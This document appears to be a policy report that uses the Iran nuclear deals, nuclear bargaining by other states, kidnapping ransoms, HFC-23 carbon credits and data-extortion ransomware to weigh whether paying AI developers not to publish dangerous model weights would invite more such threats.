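Iran's main reward for limiting its nuclear programme was relief from sanctions, whereas the Agreed Framework offered North Korea oil and reactors it had never had. In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the other governments agreed to lift many of the sanctions that kept it from selling oil and using its savings abroad. The United States pulled out in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal. In June 2026, after a war, the United States and Iran signed a second deal, which broke down within three weeks.

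### Restraint first, relief second

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, but most power stations need 3 to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. The 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, both for 15 years. Iran also had to put about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. Negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

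The American treasury secretary, Lew (2015), explained in *Written Testimony of Jacob J. Lew, Secretary of the Treasury* that Iran would get no new relief until the IAEA had verified the main steps. The agency verified them in January 2016, and the United States then suspended its nuclear-related secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for doing business with Iran. It kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights, as well as its own trade embargo, with small exceptions for goods such as carpets and airliners.

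If Iran broke the deal, the other parties could bring back United Nations sanctions through a procedure known as "snapback". Normally the Security Council has to vote to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under snapback, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from the penalty.

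Iran had much weaker protection if the payer defaulted. It had stated in the deal that it could then stop complying, but by that point it would have shipped its uranium abroad and dismantled much of its equipment.

### What the relief was worth

Estimates of the money Iran would recover ranged from about $50 billion to $150 billion. Opponents of the deal, including Donald Trump, often used the highest figure. Lew's Treasury put the total at about $100 billion and said Iran could freely use about $50 billion of it. Dubowitz (2016), who headed the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used numbers close to the Treasury's in *Fueling Terror*, his testimony to Congress against the deal.

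Much of the difference between $50 billion and $100 billion was money Iran had already committed or lost. The Washington Institute's *Iran's 'Frozen' Assets*, by Patrick Clawson, notes that Iran had earmarked at least $20 billion for future purchases. Tens of billions more were loans that Iran's own energy and banking sectors were not repaying. About $50 billion is therefore the best estimate of the new money Iran could spend where it liked. Since even the $100 billion total included bad loans, $150 billion is hard to justify.

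Nearly all of this money was already Iran's. Asian customers had paid for Iranian oil, and sanctions had trapped the payments in their countries' central banks. Clawson adds that most of it would bring the Iranian government no new revenue, because the national oil company had already sold those dollars to Iran's central bank for rials and the government had spent its share. The clearest exception was about $6 billion that foreign customers still owed the oil company, including $2.3 billion from Shell. Under Iran's budget formula, 63.5% of that, or about $3.8 billion, would go directly to the treasury.

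The freedom to sell oil was probably worth more than the frozen money. Lew estimated that sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by 60% and cost it over $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012. That is about $45 billion a year, but future sales would bring in less because oil prices had roughly halved by 2015.

Iran didn't get the full benefit even of this. Large foreign banks stayed away after 2016 because they had paid billions of dollars in fines for breaking earlier sanctions and feared more fines. Sanctions relief permits others to trade with a country, so its value depends on whether they do.

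### Ending a penalty and giving a reward

Lifting a penalty benefits the recipient without costing the payer much, and it gives others less reason to copy the recipient. Suppose a country under no sanctions starts a nuclear programme in the hope of being paid to give it up. If the payer offers only to remove the sanctions it imposes in response, the country can at best return to where it began, minus what it spent on the programme and lost under sanctions. By Lew's figures, Iran lost $160 billion in oil revenue and recovered the use of about $50 billion of its own savings, so a country seeking money would have no reason to do the same.

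The same reasoning could apply to model weights. An offer to lift export controls that the payer imposed in response to a threatened release would not attract newcomers the way a cash fund does.

This protection fails if the sanctions being lifted were imposed for something other than the nuclear programme. A government already under sanctions for supporting terrorism could start a nuclear programme, trade it for relief from those sanctions, and finish better off than it began. The 2015 deal guarded against this by leaving the terrorism and human rights sanctions in place. The 2026 memorandum did not, because the United States promised to end "all types of sanctions" as part of a final settlement.

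Repaying a debt can also become a reward, depending on when the money is paid. In January 2016 the United States agreed to repay $400 million that Iran had deposited for weapons before its 1979 revolution, with about $1.3 billion in interest. The first $400 million flew to Iran in cash on the day the settlement was announced, timed with the release of five American prisoners. President Obama said that sanctions had left no way to wire the money. Dubowitz replied that American rules already allowed banks to handle such settlements, and suggested that Iran might have got cash in exchange for the prisoners. Even if the United States owed all the money, Iran could still have learned that holding Americans made the United States pay sooner.

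The longer sanctions last, the more the country that imposed them sees relief as a concession. After a decade, its voters may see the sanctions as normal, while the country under sanctions still sees them as an injury. Each side then thinks the other is getting the better deal.

### What the inspectors could and couldn't settle

Lew defended the deal partly by arguing that the alternative was worse. He said other countries had accepted costly sanctions to stop Iran's nuclear programme and would not keep enforcing them if the United States rejected a workable agreement. He expected Iran to spend most of the money at home, where it had over half a trillion dollars of pressing investment needs and government obligations. He also thought that Iran's arming of militant groups made it especially important to keep it from getting a bomb.

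Dubowitz objected that the limits were temporary and reversible. Some would begin to lapse eight years after the deal took effect, and most would disappear within ten to fifteen. By then Iran would have a stronger economy and an industrial-scale enrichment programme, so he called the deal a "patient pathway" to nuclear weapons capability. It also did nothing about Iran's missiles, and it gave the government more money for groups such as Hezbollah.

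The IAEA's reports supported the deal's defenders on compliance. Before the United States withdrew in May 2018, the agency repeatedly found Iran within the limits on enrichment and uranium stocks. Twice in 2016 Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and each time it corrected the excess. In April 2018 Israel published documents its agents had taken from an Iranian archive. They were good evidence that Iran had lied about the extent of its earlier weapons research and kept what it had learned, but they did not show that it was enriching more than the deal allowed.

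These findings do not answer Dubowitz's main objection, because a government following a patient pathway would comply until the limits expired. That prediction could have been tested only in the 2030s. But Iran exceeded the enrichment cap in 2019, more than eleven years before it was due to expire, and after the United States had withdrawn sanctions relief.

The inspectors reported nothing about how Iran spent its money. Clawson thought freer use of foreign currency would make it easier to disguise transfers to Hezbollah, but Iran had made them before without much difficulty. A payer can check whether the recipient keeps to its limits on uranium far more easily than it can control what the recipient buys.

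### After the payer left

Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. He objected mainly to the deal's expiry dates and to what it left out. The United States restored its sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. Lew had been partly wrong. European governments opposed the sanctions, but most of their companies obeyed them, and Iran's oil exports collapsed. However, he had also called it unrealistic to expect that more pressure would make Iran capitulate, and Iran did not capitulate.

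For a year Iran stayed within the limits while it waited for Europe to make up for the lost trade. Then it began to break them in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded both the stockpile limit and the 3.67% enrichment cap, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Iranian officials said they would reverse the early steps if the relief returned. These staged breaches resembled Schelling's advice to divide a threat into smaller ones and carry out the first few.

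Whether this was extortion depends on what Iran's demand is compared with. Iran had reserved the right to stop complying if sanctions came back, so it was demanding sanctions relief that the United States had promised and then withdrawn. However, uranium enriched to 60% has almost no civilian use, so Iran was either making something to trade away or moving closer to a bomb, and the stockpile would have looked the same in both cases.

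It failed as leverage. Talks in 2021 and 2022 came close to restoring the deal, but Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again, and President Biden had no power to bind his successors. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked that month, and the United States joined by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran then barred the IAEA from those sites, so nobody outside the country could confirm what had happened to the uranium.

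Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. The United States had tried to trigger it in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. By then Iran had lived under American sanctions for seven years, so it had little relief left to lose. The threat of withdrawing a benefit deters a breach only while the recipient still receives it, and it would be even less use against a holder that had already published its model weights.

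### The June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran fired on targets in the Gulf states and, by attacking ships, closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April and then mediated a 14-paragraph memorandum, which Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). The memorandum gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final settlement.

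The table compares the 2026 US-Iran memorandum with the 2015 deal. The 2026 terms come from Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), a transcript of the version an American official read to reporters.

| | 2015 deal | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear steps before new relief | Large cuts, which inspectors verified | A promise to keep the programme as it was |
| Oil sales | Allowed after verification | Allowed at once |
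| Frozen funds | Usable after verification | To become fully usable, by procedures still to be agreed |
| Other sanctions | Those over terrorism, missiles and human rights stayed | All to end under the final settlement |
| New money | None | A plan for at least $300 billion in reconstruction and development |
| Penalty for a breach by Iran | Snapback of UN sanctions | No automatic penalty |

The two sides agreed only to work out how to dispose of the enriched uranium. At minimum, it would be down-blended at its present site under IAEA supervision, which means mixing it with less enriched uranium until it is no longer close to weapons grade. Until then, Iran would leave its nuclear programme unchanged. But inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for a year, so the United States was buying a freeze it could not verify.

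The relief began quickly, with a 60-day Treasury licence on 22 June that let Iran sell oil openly for the first time since 2018 and take payment in dollars. ABC News' *What to know about Treasury Department's temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026) notes that Iran had been using a shadow fleet of tankers to export oil all along. The licence was therefore worth only the extra sales plus the discount buyers had demanded for the risk of breaking American law, which is less than the full value of the oil.

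The frozen funds moved more slowly. Pezeshkian announced on 29 June that Iran would get back $6 billion of the $12 billion he said was held in Qatar, as Xinhua reported in *Iran's president says 6-bln-USD frozen funds in Qatar to be released* (2026). American officials said that they had unfrozen nothing. The next day Qatar said that it had not transferred the money, which was reserved for humanitarian goods under a 2023 agreement, according to Sky News Arabia's *Six billion dollars: Qatar reveals the fate of frozen Iranian funds* (2026). The United States had already used the same $6 billion in a prisoner exchange in 2023 and blocked access to it a few weeks later, so it was offering the same money twice, much as North Korea sold a freeze of the same site twice.

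Fighting resumed within two weeks of the signing. The United States accused Iran of attacking two ships with drones, and retaliated. On 7 July it revoked the oil licence after attacks on three tankers, as CBS News reported in *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* (2026). A week later it reimposed its naval blockade. The memorandum had made talks on a final settlement conditional on continued relief. This clause protected Iran if the United States took its concessions and then withdrew the relief, but it also left Iran with no obligation to negotiate once the relief stopped.

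The 60 days ended on 17 August, and those talks had not begun. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports both sides' explanations. Trump said Iran would not make the kind of deal he considered necessary, while an Iranian spokesman said American violations had made the deadline obsolete. A week later the United States widened its sanctions.

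The memorandum is a poor test of paying for nuclear restraint. The United States was also buying an end to the fighting and the reopening of the strait, at a time when the war was raising prices for American consumers, so no one can say how much of the relief was for the nuclear terms. The ceasefire also failed over shipping before the nuclear part of the deal had properly begun.

Closing the strait also let Iran ask for payment to restore passage that had been free before the war. Iran closed it because it was under attack, not to raise money. But the memorandum promised passage without charge "for 60 days only", and Iran now wants to profit from the strait.

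### Restraint costs more after a default

In 2015 Iran dismantled much of its programme before getting relief, but in 2026 it insisted on relief before it would even discuss a final nuclear settlement. The American withdrawal in 2018 is an obvious reason for the change, since Iran had made concessions first and then lost most of the benefit within two and a half years. It can't be the only reason, because Iran had also been bombed twice while its dispute with the United States was still open to negotiation, and closing the strait had given it bargaining power that it lacked in 2015.

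In the running example, distrust alone can raise the price. Suppose payment comes at the end of each year. A holder that trusts the payer needs at least 4.4 million dollars for a year's restraint, but a holder that thinks there is a 50% chance it won't be paid needs 8.9 million. The holder could instead ask for 4 million in advance, but then the payer would risk the holder taking the money and publishing the weights anyway.

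The failed bargain also became Iran's starting point for the next one. In November, Iran demanded that the United States lift its sanctions and blockade and end the war before talks resumed, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Demands End to Sanctions, Blockade and Fighting Before U.S. Talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that on 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran's demands were still those of the June memorandum. If a payer makes a generous offer in a crisis, the recipient may later treat it as the minimum.

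Trump said in November that the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that Iran still has its nuclear material. That month the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium, and asked for access to count the uranium.

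### What Iran kept when the talks failed

Trump has a different complaint about the memorandum. *Trump authorises Vance to resume talks with Iran* (Yan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that he had been privately questioning whether it was "a costly mistake", because it gave Iran time to regroup and oil revenue before the blockade returned. The article also reports a White House official's denial that Trump had second thoughts. A week later Trump openly called the memorandum a "waste of time" and said he had not liked doing it, in an interview quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Blasts Vance-Negotiated Iran Deal* (2026).

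He has a point, since Iran kept whatever it earned and the United States got no reduction in the uranium stockpile. But the loss was limited. Sputnik's *US Revokes Iran Oil License* (2026) reports that Iran had 15 days to make new oil contracts under the licence and ten more to complete them. Iran had at most four weeks without a full blockade. The largest promises, the $300 billion plan and the end of all sanctions, depended on a final settlement, so the United States lost nothing by making them.

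Whether the United States could take back the relief depended largely on its form. It could cancel an oil licence in a day, and it could still block money in a supervised account in Qatar until Iran spent it. If it had paid Iran $6 billion in cash on signing, it could not have recovered any of the money.

A payer could likewise start by offering a holder of model weights API access or a licence to buy chips, but it could not take back chips it had already delivered.

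## Have payments for restraint produced more threats elsewhere?

North Korea and Iran each traded nuclear restraint for concessions more than once, but their dealings with the United States can't show whether anyone else copied them. Too few states have bargained with their nuclear programmes to answer that question. Kidnappings, pollution credits and data thefts are far more common, so researchers can use them to measure how people responded after seeing a threat rewarded.

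### States that bargained with the bomb

A country that can make highly enriched uranium or plutonium could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly. Political scientists call this ability nuclear latency. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023) examines when a weaker state can use it to win concessions from a superpower, comparing four that tried: Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

Japan and West Germany were American allies with civil nuclear programmes. *Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe 2024) recounts how Japanese leaders hinted in the 1960s that they might not rule out nuclear weapons. Japan joined the NPT only after the United States promised stronger protection and agreed to return Okinawa. West Germany wanted to share control of NATO's nuclear forces. The United States refused but gave it a permanent seat in the group where allies discuss nuclear plans.

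Volpe's main finding is that more capability doesn't always bring more leverage. A state has to convince the United States that it will build a bomb if its demands are refused, and that it won't if they are met. The threat isn't credible if the state has too little technology. South Korea had no means of producing bomb material when it tried to bargain this way in the 1970s, and the United States cut off its access to the technology. A state with too much technology has to give up a good deal of what it has built before anyone believes its promise, as Iran did in 2015. Leverage peaks around the point where a country first becomes able to make bomb material.

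A developer with a finished AI model is well past that peak. It could publish the weights in an afternoon, so its threat is easy to believe, but it has nothing like a uranium stockpile that it could ship abroad to back up a promise of restraint. By Volpe's logic, it would have had more leverage earlier, perhaps when it had the chips and staff to train a dangerous model but had not yet done so. It could then have offered to leave the chips idle, and inspectors could have checked them. The comparison is imperfect because an open release, unlike a nuclear breach, can't stay secret. A holder that values its future payments can therefore make a fairly believable promise without inspection.

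### Did any state start a programme in order to sell it?

Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, lists seven states that bargained in this way: the four in the later book, plus Italy, Pakistan and Libya. The CIA predicted in 1975 that such cases would become more common. But Volpe thinks countries rarely acquire the technology "simply to accumulate negotiating chips", given its costs and risks. They want it for energy or weapons, and find they can also bargain with it.

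The states on the list also began bargaining for different reasons. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, separates those that chose to threaten, such as Italy and Japan, from those that bargained to relieve pressure or buy time, such as Libya and Iran. The second group would have preferred to develop their programmes in secret, so their bargaining is poor evidence that they hoped for payment from the start.

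In *Nuclear Bargaining*, Reardon (2010) studied North Korea, South Korea and Libya in more detail and reached a similar view. Whatever each state's reason for starting its nuclear programme, many of its leaders later came to see it as a bargaining chip. Reardon argues that states should rarely, if ever, be willing to start a programme for the purpose of extortion, because they would have to be confident that extortion would be rewarded and expect the reward to exceed the cost of the programme and the risk of punishment.

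A newcomer in the running example makes the same comparison and needs an 18% chance of payment. A government considering a nuclear programme faces years of sanctions and possibly an air attack on top of the cost of building it, so it would need a much higher chance of payment or a much larger reward.

Reardon also admits that a handful of cases can't answer the question, and calls moral hazard perhaps the weakest area in research on inducements. All three states he studied had nuclear programmes. A proper test would also need states without one, including some that had seen other states rewarded and some that had not.

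*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) covers states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. For each year, it records which of ten policies other governments used towards those states, from military threats to foreign aid, and whether those states expanded or cut back their nuclear facilities the following year. States with an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation cut back in 12% of cases, compared with 5% for those without one. States receiving foreign aid cut back in 6% of cases, compared with 9% for those not receiving it.

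Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works better than simple pay-offs, and warns that aid may encourage a weapons programme by providing cash. The figures give little support to that warning: states receiving aid also expanded their facilities slightly less often than others (13% against 16%), and neither effect of aid was statistically significant once Petrovics allowed for the other policies. The result for cooperation agreements is stronger, but governments choose whom to help, and they are more likely to make such agreements with states already leaning towards compromise.

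These results concern only the state that received the offer. Petrovics cites earlier research suggesting that sanctions discourage other countries from starting programmes, even when they fail to stop the sanctioned country's programme. Petrovics does not test whether rewards encourage other countries to start programmes, which is the question that matters for restraint payments.

Hinting at a nuclear programme costs much less than building one. In January 2023, for example, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, suggested that his country might need its own nuclear weapons. Three months later the United States agreed to set up a joint group for regular talks on nuclear matters, and South Korea confirmed its commitment to the NPT. Saudi officials have threatened for more than a decade to match Iran's nuclear programme but have taken few concrete steps. Volpe reports rumours that before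 October 2023 the United States was nevertheless considering support for uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, as part of a wider deal with Israel. He warns that such support could lead to further Saudi demands, and to similar ones from South Korea and perhaps Poland.

The best time to buy out a programme is before it exists. In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) recommends that the United States offer allies political, economic and military help at the earliest stage, because a country with working plants will find them hard to trade away, but he acknowledges a high risk of moral hazard. If the payer rewards countries that have only plans, a country can start a negotiation by announcing one. A payer who wanted to stop dangerous AI models before anyone trained them would have the same problem, because developers could seek payment by announcing plans to train them.

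### Ukraine and Libya

Two countries gave up almost all their nuclear assets in return for benefits, so it makes sense to check whether either had acquired the assets in order to sell them.

Ukraine inherited rather than built the nuclear weapons it gave up. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained on its territory, although Moscow kept operational control of them. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In exchange, Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations, the United States would contribute at least 175 million dollars towards dismantling, and both countries, along with Britain, would promise to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left in 1996.

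Ukraine inherited its nuclear weapons, so it had no build cost and can't have built them in order to be paid to give them up. It still bargained hard. It took longer to commit to disarming than Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had also inherited warheads, and in November 1993 its parliament attached conditions, including compensation, to its approval of an arms reduction treaty. The case is therefore better evidence of holding out for better terms than of copying others who were paid. A similar situation could arise in AI if someone acquired a powerful model cheaply by buying a bankrupt developer or stealing its files.

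Libya's case is closer to speculation. The country had wanted nuclear weapons since the 1970s, and in the late 1990s it bought a ready-made centrifuge plant through the smuggling network run by Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December 2003 it promised to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, hoping to escape sanctions and improve relations with the West. The nuclear programme was still far from producing a bomb. According to Volpe, Libya had tested one small group of centrifuges in October 2000 and assembled three groups by April 2002, then taken them apart and boxed them.

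Some of the timing fits the idea that Libya built up its nuclear program to bargain it away. Reardon finds that Libya stepped up its nuclear work in the mid and late 1990s, when its economy and diplomatic isolation were at their worst and it most needed something to trade. Its leaders were also becoming more open to American offers.

But Libya kept its nuclear programme secret, which is odd if it built the programme to trade away. Its officials first offered to give up only chemical weapons and missiles. They revealed the full extent of the nuclear programme after Britain and the United States, which had penetrated Khan's network, showed them some of their intelligence. A state that planned to trade away a nuclear programme might also hide it at first, because the programme is most exposed to attack before it can produce bomb material. Even so, Libya most likely wanted a bomb, made poor progress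 and traded away what it had.

Both sellers were later attacked, which would hardly encourage imitators. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. In Libya, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and North Korea's foreign ministry said then that the West had tricked him into disarming. A government that studied these cases might decide to keep its weapons rather than sell them. If so, the lack of imitators is partly due to the payers' poor record, and a payer with a better record might attract more of them.

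### Ransoms and later kidnappings

Kidnapping is common enough for researchers to estimate the effect of payment. Brandt and colleagues sorted countries into three groups by how often their governments concede to terrorists, then modeled the rate of kidnappings, allowing the average to shift at particular dates. They estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

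These effects are large, but they don't show that refusal keeps people safe. The United States has a policy of making no concessions, yet terrorists kidnapped more Americans after 2001 than citizens of any other country. Kidnappers also want publicity, and an American hostage brings plenty of it. Other researchers have found only meagre and unconvincing evidence that the American policy deters kidnappers, partly because the kidnappers in the cases they studied usually made their demands to other governments.

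Both findings could be right, since paying ransoms may lead to more kidnappings even if some would happen without payment. The estimates may also overstate the effect of payment, because a group that negotiates successfully is probably better organised than one that fails, and might have taken more hostages the next year even without the money.

Refusing to pay ransoms can also lead to hostages' deaths, which a count of kidnappings leaves out. France tried to take a harder line in 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau from al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahara, but it did not stop paying altogether. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports that 12 of the 16 deaths of French hostages in its database came after the failed rescue. Refusing to pay was not the only cause, because France was also launching more rescue raids, and at least some of the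 hostages died in those raids or in revenge for them.

The kidnapping estimates give a rough idea of how much imitation could cost a payer, though AI developers may respond quite differently from kidnappers. In the running example, suppose ten holders of separately dangerous models each demand 150 million dollars. Paying them all costs 1.5 billion dollars. Refusing them all costs 400 million dollars for each one that then publishes, so refusal is cheaper if fewer than 37.5% of them would publish. If payment attracts 64% to 87% more demands, as in the later kidnapping figures, the cost of paying rises to between 2.5 and 2.8 billion dollars. Refusal is then cheaper unless more than about 62% to 70% of the original ten would publish.

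### Waste gas made for the money

Carbon credits are another example of payment for restraint, and one that doesn't require guessing at kidnappers' motives. HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide does. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the treaty's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits by burning the gas and sell them to governments and companies with emissions targets. At 10 euros a credit, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 brought in 117,000 euros.

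In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007), the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that the equipment and running costs of burning the gas came to less than 100 million euros, while the credits paid for it were worth 4.7 billion. Manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. A factory whose waste gas amounted to 3% of its output would get 351 credits for every tonne of refrigerant it made, worth 3,510 euros at 10 euros each.

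A factory in that position could earn more by making more refrigerant than its customers wanted, or by running its process so that it produced more waste. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss showed in 2015 that factories in Russia had responded to this kind of incentive. The factories earned credits under another part of the Kyoto Protocol for destroying HFC-23 and a second powerful greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride. When the rules began to allow credits for extra waste, all these factories increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels.

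This is the clearest evidence that payment can create the harm it is meant to prevent. Schneider and Kollmuss used the factories' own monitoring reports to compare the same factories before and after they could profit from producing more waste. A surge in demand for refrigerant might explain a rise in one gas, but not so easily a rise in both. The study covered only a few factories, but it included every project of this kind in Russia, so the result doesn't come from selecting the worst factories.

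The credits also led many factories to stop releasing HFC-23 into the air, which they had been doing before anyone offered them money. Measured against the predicted baseline, burning that gas was genuine restraint. But the extra gas would not have existed without the credits, so the payer was in the position of someone buying relief from a speculator.

The payments were also hard to end. They began as help with a cleaner process, but the factories came to expect them, and withdrawing them brought a threat. In 2011 the European Union, the largest market for the credits, decided to stop accepting them from 2013. Later that year an official at the Chinese government fund that handled revenue from such projects warned that factories would stop burning the gas if nobody bought the credits. Burning it would have cost them a tiny fraction of what they had already earned.

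The nearest equivalent for model weights would be a developer that deliberately trained a more dangerous model, or several slightly different ones, to collect a separate payment for each. Fine-tuning an existing model to make a variant costs little, just as producing more waste cost the factories little.

### Paying to keep stolen data secret

Criminals who break into a company's network used to make money mainly by locking its files and selling the key. In late 2019 a group called Maze began to steal the files first and threaten to publish them. Others soon copied the method. Coveware, which negotiates with attackers for victims, found that 70% of the ransomware attacks it handled in the last quarter of 2020 included a threat to leak data.

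Other attackers imitated the tactic quickly, partly because it took almost no extra work. They were already inside the networks, so they only had to copy the files and add a second threat. Victims who had backups could restore their locked files without paying, but backups couldn't stop the attackers from publishing the copies.

A victim can test a decryption key by trying it on the files, but cannot check a promise to delete stolen data. In December 2024 a hacker copied the records of tens of millions of pupils and teachers from PowerSchool, which makes software for schools in the United States and Canada. He demanded about $2.85 million in bitcoin. PowerSchool paid and received a video that appeared to show someone deleting the files.

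In May 2025 several school districts in the United States and Canada, including Toronto's, received new demands that used the same data. PowerSchool said the samples matched what the hacker had stolen the previous December. Also in May, American prosecutors charged a 19-year-old student from Massachusetts with the original attack, and a court later sentenced him to four years in prison. The new demands may have come from him, from a partner or from someone else who had a copy, but this made little difference to the schools. Each district could also be pressed to pay because it had its own reasons to fear a leak, even though PowerSchool had already paid to prevent one.

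After hackers attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, in February 2024, its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of 22 million dollars. The gang's leaders apparently kept the whole sum. The partner who had carried out the attack still had the data, and weeks later a second gang was demanding money for it. Police who seized the servers of another group, LockBit, that February found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted.

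Victims seem to have learned not to pay. In early 2019, before leak threats became common, 85% of Coveware's clients paid. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was 23%, and only 19% where the attackers had stolen data without locking any files. These are the clients of one firm, and companies that hire a professional negotiator may be less likely to pay than others. But such a large fall among the same firm's clients is probably real.

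Attacks have continued despite the fall in payment. If an attack costs 10,000 dollars and a successful demand brings in 200,000, the attacker breaks even when one victim in 20 pays. Nearly all victims would have to refuse before such attacks became unprofitable. The same reasoning applies to someone who steals a model for 1 million dollars rather than building one for 60 million.

### Which cases are most like model weights?

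Stolen data is the closest match to model weights because both can be copied freely and neither can be recalled once released. Anyone paying to keep weights unreleased should therefore expect the problems that PowerSchool had, particularly if many people have had copies. The main difference is that data thieves are usually anonymous criminals with little to lose, while an AI developer is identifiable and has customers and a reputation that it would damage by selling the same promise twice.

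HFC-23 is the second-closest comparison. The factories were lawful businesses dealing with a public scheme, as most developers would be, and they could cheaply produce more of the gas they were paid to destroy. The comparison is weaker because inspectors could measure the gas, and burning destroyed it permanently.

Nuclear programmes are less like model weights than their prominence in AI debates might suggest, but they show how states behave, and states are the holders a payer has least power over. Nuclear programmes are also expensive and slow, like training a leading model. Kidnapping is the least similar case, because a hostage, unlike model weights, can't be copied, and a family that gets its relative back has what it paid for. Kidnapping is still useful as evidence about a payer's reputation among people it has never dealt with.

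| Field | What it shares with model weights | Where it differs | Evidence that payment led to more threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Free copies, no proof of deletion, permanent release | Holders are mostly anonymous criminals | Strong for repeated demands, fairly strong for imitation |
| HFC-23 | Lawful holders who can add to the threat cheaply | Measurable, and destroyed for good | Strong, from a small number of factories |
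| Nuclear programmes | States as holders, high build cost | Inspectors can count and seal equipment | Strong for using existing programmes as leverage, weak for starting them |
| Kidnapping | A payer with a reputation among strangers | Each hostage is unique and goes home | Fairly strong, though refusal doesn't end it |

Across the four fields, payment drew the greatest response where threats were easy to produce. Factories only had to change how they ran an existing process, and hackers only had to add a line to a ransom note. No state clearly built a nuclear programme in order to sell it, although several bargained with programmes they had built for other reasons, and others bargained with talk alone, which was easier still. This supports the earlier argument that a payer for model weights has more to fear from bluffers, thieves and fine-tuned variants than from newcomers training a leading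 model from scratch.

The known cases of stolen data probably make payment look worse than it is, because a company that pays a hacker and never hears from him again has no reason to tell anyone. Reardon notes a similar bias in nuclear research, which concentrates on hard cases such as North Korea and Iran because disputes between allies are often settled privately. Successful buyouts and successful threats by allies may therefore both be more common than they seem.

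Governments often pay kidnappers in secret and deny it. If researchers class some of these governments as refusing to pay, they will underestimate both the difference between payers and refusers and the effect of payment.

The HFC-23 figures are the least vulnerable to this problem, because factories had to report their waste gas to earn any credits. But the incentive was also much larger than in the running example. Wara estimated that the credits were worth at least 47 times the cost of destroying the gas, while a holder paid 150 million dollars receives less than four times the 40 million it gives up by not releasing its model.

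## Do today's open-weight developers have the means and motive to extort?

The companies best placed to threaten a release of model weights in late 2026 are those that already publish them. The strongest of these are Chinese: Moonshot AI (Kimi models), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), and DeepSeek. Meta, Google and Nvidia also publish weights, but their open models trail the Chinese ones in coding and general ability, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026).

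*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months. Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading open models performed about as well in this area as closed models released four to seven months earlier (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). In 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

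### Would they publish anyway?

Moonshot would almost certainly release its weights if no one paid it not to. It announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, began selling access at once, and published the weights on 27 July. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot put that model on sale on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot used the time between announcement and release to sell access, whereas an extortionist would have used it to demand payment for withholding the weights. Its dated promises are also good evidence of what it would do without payment, because it made them before anyone had offered to pay for restraint.

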